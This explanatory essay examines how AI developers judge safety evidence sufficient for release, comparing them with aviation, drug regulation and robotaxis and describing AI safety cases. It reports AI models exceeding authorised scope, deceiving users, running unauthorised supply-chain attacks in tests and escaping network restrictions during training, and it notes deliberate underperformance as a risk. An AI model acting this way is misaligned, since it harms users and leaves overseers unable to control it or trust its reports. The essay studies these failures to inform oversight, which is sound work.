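- Did the developer state its bar before seeing the results? If it didn't, it could have chosen a bar that the model would clear.
- Could the testing have come out against release? In Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, the company went back to the five people who gave worrying answers. A process that rechecks only bad news is less likely to end in a rejection.
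- Has it ever come out against release?
- Did the developer finish the testing before it decided?
- Did acting on the results cost the developer anything, such as sales, time or useful features?

A short record without rejections proves little. If a company's bar stopped one model in ten at random, the company would still approve ten in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A company may also repair its models until they pass, so a bar that works well might rarely cause a public rejection. A public rejection is therefore much more informative than another approval.

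### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks without human help in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day.

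Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Digital Trends reported that it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Jain told the Journal that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the Journal didn't say which, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

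The model had improved in another way, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that pushes harder past obstacles may also push past limits its user set. OpenAI gave more weight to the failures than to the extra persistence, which it could have presented as a reason to release the model.

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the clearest public case of a leading developer's safety tests stopping a release. OpenAI had the results before the launch, and they counted against a model it had expected to ship. Acting on them was also costly. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the decision as a publicity stunt,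 but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

The decision did OpenAI little harm, though. OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and said more were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI kept the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra to build later versions on, and it published the system card for GPT-6.2 about seven weeks after the announcement. The timing may also have helped OpenAI politically. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day while their companies faced pressure over misuse, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

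### What the Astra decision leaves unknown

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a numerical bar for the behaviour that stopped the model. Jain called the bar "extremely high" but gave no score for staying within scope or for honest reporting. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed it narrowly or by a wide margin, or whether another model with the same scores would also have failed.

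OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which makes the bar even harder to infer. Before that release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises. It published the findings on the day OpenAI confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Even so, OpenAI released a model that had serious trouble staying within scope, then held back its successor partly because of the same kind of problem.

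The two decisions could be consistent. OpenAI may require a new model to be no worse than the last one, which would explain why Jain compared the two versions. It may have raised its standard in September, or its own tests may have measured something that AISI's didn't. Each explanation has different implications for the next model. For example, a rule against getting worse would allow a model as deceptive as its predecessor, however deceptive that was.

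Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI would keep to the same bar under more commercial pressure. Caution was unusually easy in September. Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backed the idea. OpenAI had also just paused training on its most capable models after a separate incident on September 20, when a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If a rival had just launched a much better model, OpenAI might have weighed the same two evaluations differently, and its framework allows it to relax some requirements in response to competitors.

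Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to delay but shouldn't have been the one to decide. Even if OpenAI stays careful, Jackson argues, its rivals have strong incentives to take advantage of the delay, so governments should assess models and decide whether to release them. A regulator would remove the conflict of interest, but its decisions could be just as hard to predict as OpenAI's if it kept its standard private.

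The decision refutes the strongest version of the charge that safety tests are symbolic, which is that no result would ever stop a release. It is much weaker evidence of where OpenAI sets its threshold for release. In November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. If it published a limit for its next model, outsiders could check whether it was keeping to those requirements.

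### Restrictions, repairs and delays

Companies restrict releases more often than they cancel them. Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of critical software. It was willing to give up sales to everyone else so that defenders could fix flaws first. But this was a decision about who could safely use the model, so it doesn't show what evaluation result would have led Anthropic to withhold the model completely.

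Testing can also change a model without changing the decision to release it. For example, after SecureBio shared its findings on DNA screening, OpenAI supplied a safer version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed also found problems that developers could work on, though none led a company to withhold a model.

General delays are harder to interpret. When Amodei set out his proposals for pacing AI development, Mathur reported that Anthropic was delaying its next model until January. Such a delay can be expensive, but it doesn't show that a bad test result can stop a particular model if the company would have slowed everything down whatever its tests found.

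### Late and missing reports

Developers sometimes publish the report after releasing the model, or don't publish one at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card, and said it wasn't a frontier model.

Neither case shows that the company skipped its safety tests, since it could have finished them before release and published the results later or not at all. OpenAI's reason is sensible in principle, because a model that adds no new abilities may need less scrutiny. But the public had to accept OpenAI's own judgement that this model needed less. Google's "experimental" label made less difference to the risk, since people could still use the model.

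A late report can't help users decide whether to adopt a model at launch, and criticism of it can't affect the initial decision to release the model. Outside findings can also come too late. OpenAI may have known AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra before the release, but the public learned of them about four weeks after OpenAI published its system card. Since January 2026, California's disclosure law has made it riskier for large developers not to publish reports.

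### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Developers have also rewritten thresholds as their models approached them. In February 2026, Anthropic struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Later that month, it replaced the policy that set this threshold, citing the limits of evaluation science. It reworded the new policy's automated-research threshold in April and July, saying both times that it was clarifying what counted as faster progress.

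The rewordings look suspicious because both probably made the threshold harder to cross, and METR later thought that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed it. But the explanations are reasonable, and in November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, which a company trying to avoid the threshold by redefining it would be unlikely to do. However, the announcement came a day after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, and crossing the threshold wouldn't have blocked the release.

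OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would replace its own rules, which it called out of date, as its models approached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The immediate changes were stricter. According to eWeek, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It wouldn't have needed to take either step if it only wanted to lower its standards.

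But two weeks later OpenAI approved GPT-6 Astra under the framework it was replacing. Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that an organisation can answer criticism by promising reform, but that this undermines the rules it still has. A change of threshold is most worrying when it allows a model that the old version would have stopped. A developer could address this by assessing the model against both versions of the framework and publishing both results.

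### When safety scores rise with capability

A report can also look reassuring because its safety tests partly measure how capable the model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warned in *Safetywashing* that companies could then present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

To see how often this could happen, they first gave each model a single capability score. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put each benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. With *B*ᵢⱼ as model *i*'s rescaled result on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ as that benchmark's weight,

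capability score of model *i* = *B*ᵢ₁*w*₁ + *B*ᵢ₂*w*₂ + … + *B*ᵢ₁₂*w*₁₂

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable of any two models always does better on the safety benchmark. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse.

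MT-Bench, which uses 80 multi-turn questions to measure how well answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had a 62.1% correlation. Both tests' correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same as their correlations with capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the two "alignment" tests behaved much like additional capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study had high correlations with capability, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work.

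A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates highly with general ability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems may cause fewer accidents, although they could do more damage if misused. But if every larger model automatically does better on a test, a rising score isn't evidence that the developer did any special work on safety. And if a new model only has to do no worse than the last one, the test will almost never block a release. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, became better at finishing tasks and worse at staying within its limits, so OpenAI's tests must have measured something besides general ability.

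The study used models that are now old, and preference tests such as MT-Bench are not the main evidence in current decisions about weapons or cyberattacks. A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test with random scores would have one too. Ren and colleagues recommend that makers of new safety benchmarks report this correlation, because they found it hard to predict which tests would track capability.

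*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label ranked models consistently, but those with the same safety label did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks were often close to zero or negative. A developer's model could therefore do well on one refusal benchmark and badly on another, and the developer could choose which result to report. Some disagreement may be legitimate, because refusing weapons requests and refusing rude jokes are different abilities.

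The same seems to be true of agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a check of 12 models in which four agent-safety benchmarks showed little agreement with each other. It also cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks that found repeated gaps between the behaviour testers measured and the risks they claimed to assess.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety tests differ from capability tests because they involve a judgement about harm. GPT-5 writes better than GPT-2, for instance, but someone could judge it less safe because, unlike GPT-2, it can help design weapons. On that view, safety could fall as capability rises, even while scores on some safety benchmarks improve.

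More encouragingly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agents, finds that capability and safety are only partly correlated. Training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than general improvements alone would predict. Developers can act on the results of tests that detect this difference.

### What a duty to publish can achieve

A report can affect later releases even if it has no effect on the one it accompanies. To publish a result, a company has to run the test, record the conditions and get someone to approve the wording, and staff doing this work may find problems that nobody would otherwise have looked for. METR's request for details about the training of Claude Opus 4 led Anthropic to investigate and correct a claim in its risk assessment.

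Publishing the reports also lets outsiders find errors that the company missed or had reason to overlook. METR could criticise Anthropic's staff survey because it could see how the questions were worded. Stein-Perlman could complain about unexplained verdicts in 2025 because the companies had published their results alongside the verdicts. By 2026, OpenAI was giving indicative thresholds for its biology tests, though perhaps not because of the criticism.

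Laws can lead companies to publish documents even without defining how much evidence is enough. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets new laws. The document is partly symbolic, but journalists, regulators and rival companies can compare it with what OpenAI does, and rivals can copy it. Reed and colleagues found that each company they compared followed some good reporting practices that another lacked, so published reports can spread better methods before anyone agrees on a standard.

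These benefits depend on what the company publishes. A long report can take months of work and still omit the one fact that would expose a bad decision, such as a limit that staff abandoned after seeing the score. A rule that requires a report only with each released model also wouldn't make OpenAI publish the tests that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, even though those tests are probably more informative about its standard for release than those of any model it approved.

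## How do aviation, medicine and self-driving cars decide that evidence is enough?

Regulators of aircraft and medicines set their standards decades ago, and they can refuse a product that falls short. Companies that make self-driving cars mostly set their own targets, which makes them more like AI developers. In all three fields, people approve products even though they can't test them long enough to rule out deaths.

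### One failure in a billion flight hours

American and European aviation regulators require any system failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. The European guidance explains the number. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs were to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

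(1 / 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The figure of 100 was a rough assumption, but the other figures came from real accidents. Less serious failures have looser limits of one per 10 million hours for "hazardous" failures and one per 100,000 hours for "major" ones.

Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often a pump or a wire will fail. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes that stay hidden until a particular input exposes them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to measure a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, which is an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Running one copy until its first failure would take about 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000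 copies at once would take 114 years. The regulators' target is ten times looser, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in each hour. By the rule of three, showing that software meets it would still take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one copy.

Some engineers hoped to save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

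Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But people tend to make similar mistakes. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. For very reliable programs, nobody can check whether failures are independent, because joint failures could be too rare to show up in 100 years of testing but still common enough for the system to miss its reliability target.

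Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. If a person starts with no view about a program's failure rate and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, one standard calculation puts the chance that it survives another *s* hours at

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the chance is 50%, so even a billion hours without a failure would give only even odds of getting through the next billion without one. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

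Certifiers therefore look at how the developer built the software. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets stricter requirements the worse a failure would be. For the most critical software, developers must trace each requirement to the code and to tests, have independent people check much of the work, and show that their tests exercised every condition in every decision the code makes. The certifier doesn't estimate the software's probability of failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

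No experiment can show that a careful process produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours, as Butler and Finelli also pointed out. Confidence in the process comes mainly from decades of service in which software has rarely caused a plane crash.

### How the 737 MAX got its certificate

The Boeing 737 MAX was certified under these rules before two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", so the rules allowed it once in 100,000 flight hours instead of once in a billion. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds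 to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing hadn't given the FAA the certification documents that described how much stronger it had made MCAS during development. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

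The billion-hour limit was clear and strict, but it applied only if someone classified the failure correctly. AI developers make a similar classification when they decide which capability threshold a model has reached. If they decide that a dangerous model is below a threshold it has actually reached, even good rules for that threshold won't apply to it.

### "Substantial evidence" that a drug works

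In 1962, the US Congress began requiring proof that new drugs work, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, quotes the full definition, which requires that qualified experts be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have the effect its label describes.

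That wording is hardly more precise than "sufficient" in an AI company's framework, but FDA's regulations and guidance make it much more specific. A good trial needs a comparison group, a fair way of assigning patients to treatments, and measures against bias, such as not telling patients or doctors who is getting the drug. The company chooses the main outcome and the analysis before seeing the results, and FDA expects to discuss the plan with the company early in development. The usual threshold is a one-sided significance level of 0.025, so a drug with no effect would pass at most 2.5% of the time.

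The FDA long interpreted the law as requiring two such trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. A useless drug would pass both only about once in 1,600 attempts (0.025 × 0.025). Since 1997, the agency could also accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial.

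FDA is now making a single pivotal trial, previously the exception, its default requirement for drug approval. Prasad and Makary, two of its top officials, announced the change in February 2026 in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Draft guidance followed in June, with comments due by September 22. It says a single trial should either be highly persuasive or come with strong supporting evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. FDA can still ask for a second trial, but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the agency may now have to justify doing so. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

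The chance that a drug works after one successful trial depends on how likely it was to work beforehand. Suppose a trial passes 90% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. If half of all drugs tested work, about 3% of those that pass will be useless. If only one in 20 works, about 35% of those that pass will be useless, and requiring a second successful trial would cut that to about 1.4%. The draft guidance warns that the 0.025 limit may be too lenient when there is little reason to expect a drug to work. It also allows a looser limit in some cases, such as for a rare and deadly disease with no other treatment. Whatever the limit, the company and FDA are supposed to agree on it before the trial.

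### Weighing a drug's benefits and risks

Every drug has side effects, so the FDA must also judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the use on the label. A riskier drug needs a larger or more certain benefit, but there is no general pass mark for this judgement. A trial big enough to show that a drug works may also be too small to reveal a rare harm. For drugs that people take for years for conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidance suggests giving the drug to about 1,500 people before approval. If none of them suffers a particular harm, by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as one in 500.

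Harms are also easy to miss when they are slow to appear or common in untreated people. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and millions of people had taken it by the time its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004. Merck withdrew it after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

FDA can also relax its standard after seeing the results. In 2019, Biogen stopped two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because they seemed likely to fail, then said that fuller data showed a benefit in one of them. Ten of FDA's 11 outside advisers rejected that trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. FDA still approved the drug in 2021 because it reduced protein plaques in the brain, which the agency thought reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The law allowed approval on that basis, but FDA had told its advisers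 that it wasn't relying on plaques.

### 275 million miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. If self-driving cars were exactly that dangerous, their chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be (1 − 0.0000000109)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

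*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is almost exactly the distance needed if there are no deaths. But at least one person has died in a crash involving its cars. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit them, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo may not have been to blame, but the death rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of blame. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

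The comparison has other problems. Waymo's miles are on surface streets in five urban areas, whereas the human rate covers all American roads. The cars' software changed over those miles, so they don't all test the same version. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

### How Waymo approves a release

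Waymo can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before every software release, so it relies on a mix of simulation, road tests and data from earlier versions. It reviews each release against twelve criteria, according to its own paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). One criterion compares the software with a benchmark, such as a model of a sober, attentive human driver, on how well it avoids simulated collisions. Others cover predicted crash rates, traffic rules, blocked traffic, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and cybersecurity. Some concern the development process, such as whether staff have dealt with all the relevant bugs.

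The specialists responsible for each method recommend targets before the review begins. A committee of senior leaders considers the targets, and Waymo's Safety Board approves them. The same groups then go through the results, and the board makes the final decision. It also decides which roads, weather conditions and cities to release the software for, how quickly to release it, and for how many miles.

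Waymo's process has most of the parts of a sufficiency criterion, including targets set in advance, stated conditions of use and a named decision-maker. But Waymo doesn't publish the full set of targets, and the board weighs the twelve results together without a formula. Missing one target therefore doesn't necessarily stop a release, although single events have blocked deployments. Favarò and colleagues say that the criteria aren't enough by themselves, and that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

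Cruise, another robotaxi company, shows the risk of relying on a developer's own account. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying that its cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

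### What the crash data show

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The institute's results by city, given in Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) and by Clubic, look quite different from Waymo's.

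| City | Injury crashes through June 2026 (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |

Both sets of figures could be right, because they cover different kinds of crash and different periods. The human crash rate is also partly an estimate. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. The correction matters little here, but it could change the conclusion for a company whose cars were only slightly safer than human drivers.

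Raw crash counts are harder to interpret. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo cars in six months. But companies must report any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property. Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that IIHS researchers looked at 736 self-driving crashes and estimated that people would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because they had no mileage data for its competitors.

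Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that records collected for another purpose can be accurate but still unsuitable for comparing systems. California, for example, has required companies to report how often their test cars disengaged from self-driving mode. A company that tests in heavy traffic could report more disengagements than a rival that has worse software but tests on emptier roads. A fair comparison requires measuring the same outcome under similar conditions, recording it with similar methods and counting the opportunities for it to occur. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how safe any car is.

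AI incident reports have the same weakness. If one developer reports 20 serious cases of misuse and another reports five, the first may have a less safe model, four times as many users, or better monitoring. Lin and colleagues recommend that evaluators first decide what claim they want to make, then work out what data they need to support it. They also point out that the operator usually has the best data and the strongest interest in the result. They recommend openness about methods, outside audits and independent replication rather than excluding operators, which would often make a good evaluation impossible.

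### What carries over to general-purpose AI

AI developers could set their criteria in advance. Waymo does this for software that changes often, and the FDA's experience shows that even a vague legal standard can work if the company and the regulator agree beforehand on what a particular trial must show. Having an independent body make the decision would also help, but the 737 MAX case shows that this body needs enough staff and information to challenge the company's assumptions.

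A defined domain of use is harder for AI developers to copy. The FDA approves a drug for the use on its label, and Waymo approves software for particular roads and weather. An AI developer can limit some uses, as Anthropic does by offering Mythos only to vetted customers, but people use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never considered. A developer could define narrower domains, such as customer service without access to outside tools, and approve the model for each separately.

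A target like one failure in a billion hours is also less meaningful when people deliberately misuse a system. Such a target suits failures that happen by chance at a fairly stable rate, whereas an attacker looks for the one input that works and then shares it. Waymo's cybersecurity criterion is a better example to follow because it accounts for how difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do.

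AI developers also can't copy all of aviation's process checks. A programmer can trace a requirement to particular lines of code, but nobody can trace one to particular numbers among the billions that a language model learns in training. A developer can show that it tested and secured a model carefully, but not why the model behaves as it does.

Aviation's target came from known accident rates, and drug trials and crash studies compare a product with an established alternative. AI has no record of past catastrophes to calculate a target from. For misuse, a reasonable baseline is what the same person could do without the model, and the laboratory trial of beginners used this kind of comparison. There is no agreed baseline for an AI agent that might deceive its developer, and comparing it with the previous model would only show whether the problem was getting worse.

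Frequent updates make it harder to decide that evidence is enough. A drug keeps the same active ingredient for decades, so evidence about it accumulates, while an AI company may replace a model within months. Waymo handles updates by reusing data from earlier versions where it is still relevant, checking whether anything got worse, and capping how far a new version may drive. A staged release similarly limits exposure to a new AI model, but it offers little protection against a catastrophe that a single user could cause.

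## Can a structured safety argument replace a pass mark?

Engineers who can't test a system long enough to measure its risk can instead write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with a top claim, such as "this reactor is safe to run at this site". The engineers break that claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with a test, calculation or inspection. They also record objections to each step and try to answer them.

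Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators submit safety cases to a regulator, which can refuse to accept them. The Ministry of Defence also came to require them for military equipment. Engineers should start a safety case early in development and keep revising it until they take the system out of service, whereas a release report mostly explains one decision.

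In 2024, researchers proposed the method for the most advanced AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a sketch of a safety case for a widely available model, with a warning that a real case built this way might not be sufficient or sound. A month later, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a much more detailed template, covering the risk of cyberattacks, in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). It relies on arguing inability, meaning that the model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards. A developer can also argue that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm (control), or that it would behave well even if it could do harm (trustworthiness). Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood of the three arguments.

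### An argument that a model can't enable serious cyberattacks

The table follows one branch of the template from the top claim down to the test results.

| Step | Claim | Support | Recorded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The claims below | |
| Kinds of attack | Neither familiar nor new kinds of attack pose an unacceptable risk | Tests for familiar attacks, monitoring and an emergency plan for new ones | Harm could spread faster than the developer responds |
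| Threat model | The model can't make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure | Expert analysis of attackers, methods and targets | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| Proxy tasks | Low scores on two sets of hacking exercises show that the model lacks this ability | Expert opinion and experiments with people | Developers may pick tasks that the model does badly |
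| Results | The model scores below an apprentice, and the score reflects its full ability | Test records, fine-tuning and independent review | Attackers may have better tools or training data |

The developer can list and test for familiar attacks, but not attacks nobody has thought of, so it has to watch for new methods, revise the safety case when they appear and be ready to take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and can't effectively withdraw a model whose weights they have published.

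A threat model combines an attacker, a method and a target. The developer tests at least the easiest ones, assuming that a model that can't enable the simplest harmful attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones. That isn't always true, because a model might be useless to a beginner but still save a skilled team weeks of work. The template measures only whether the model makes attackers more skilled, and Goemans and colleagues want later versions to cover larger or more frequent attacks.

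The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player searches a flawed system for a hidden string. One set tests finding flaws and the other exploiting them. To set the limit, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search.

Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the exercises, non-experts solve 10%, and the model solves 20% with occasional hints from a tester. The model scores below the apprentices, so the claim about its score holds. If the exercises are a good guide to real attacks, the developer can conclude that the model won't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level. If the same is true for the other easy threat models, and the developer can catch new kinds of attack in time, the top claim follows.

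The step most likely to fail is the claim that the score reflects the model's full ability, because tests provide only a lower bound on ability. An increase like the one in METR's retest of Claude Sonnet 3.6 would raise the model's score in this example from 20% to about 48%, above the apprentices' score. The argument would then fail even though the original results were recorded correctly.

Goemans and colleagues recommend improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain, then having independent reviewers examine the transcripts. They also suggest setting cautious limits in case attackers do better. But they consider only two reasons why a score might be too low: testers who don't try hard enough, and a model that underperforms on purpose. They assume, without evidence, that there are no others.

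OpenAI can no longer make this argument about GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the system card passage thezvi quotes, both models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so their safety cases have to rely on control or trustworthiness instead.

### How much confidence a safety case deserves

The claims in the template are either true or false, so a reader can't tell whether the developer is nearly certain of them or only thinks them more likely than not. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) addresses this problem for a cyber inability argument with a method called Assurance 2.0. Reviewers first check that the reasoning is logically sound and complete, then try to express their belief in the top claim as a probability.

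Suppose a developer is 90% confident that it has identified the threat models that matter, 85% that the exercises are a good guide to them, 80% that testers brought out the model's full ability, 99% that the results contain no material errors and 90% that it could handle new kinds of attack. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.55

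Each step looks fairly solid, but the argument as a whole is only slightly more likely to hold than not. If the judgements aren't independent, the probability that it holds could range from 44%, if the doubts never overlap, to 80%, if they overlap as much as possible.

The calculation helps the developer decide what to work on. Raising confidence in elicitation from 80% to 95% would raise overall confidence from 55% to 65%, while removing all doubt about errors in the results would add less than one percentage point. The calculation could also help the developer decide when to stop, but only if someone has already chosen a target confidence level.

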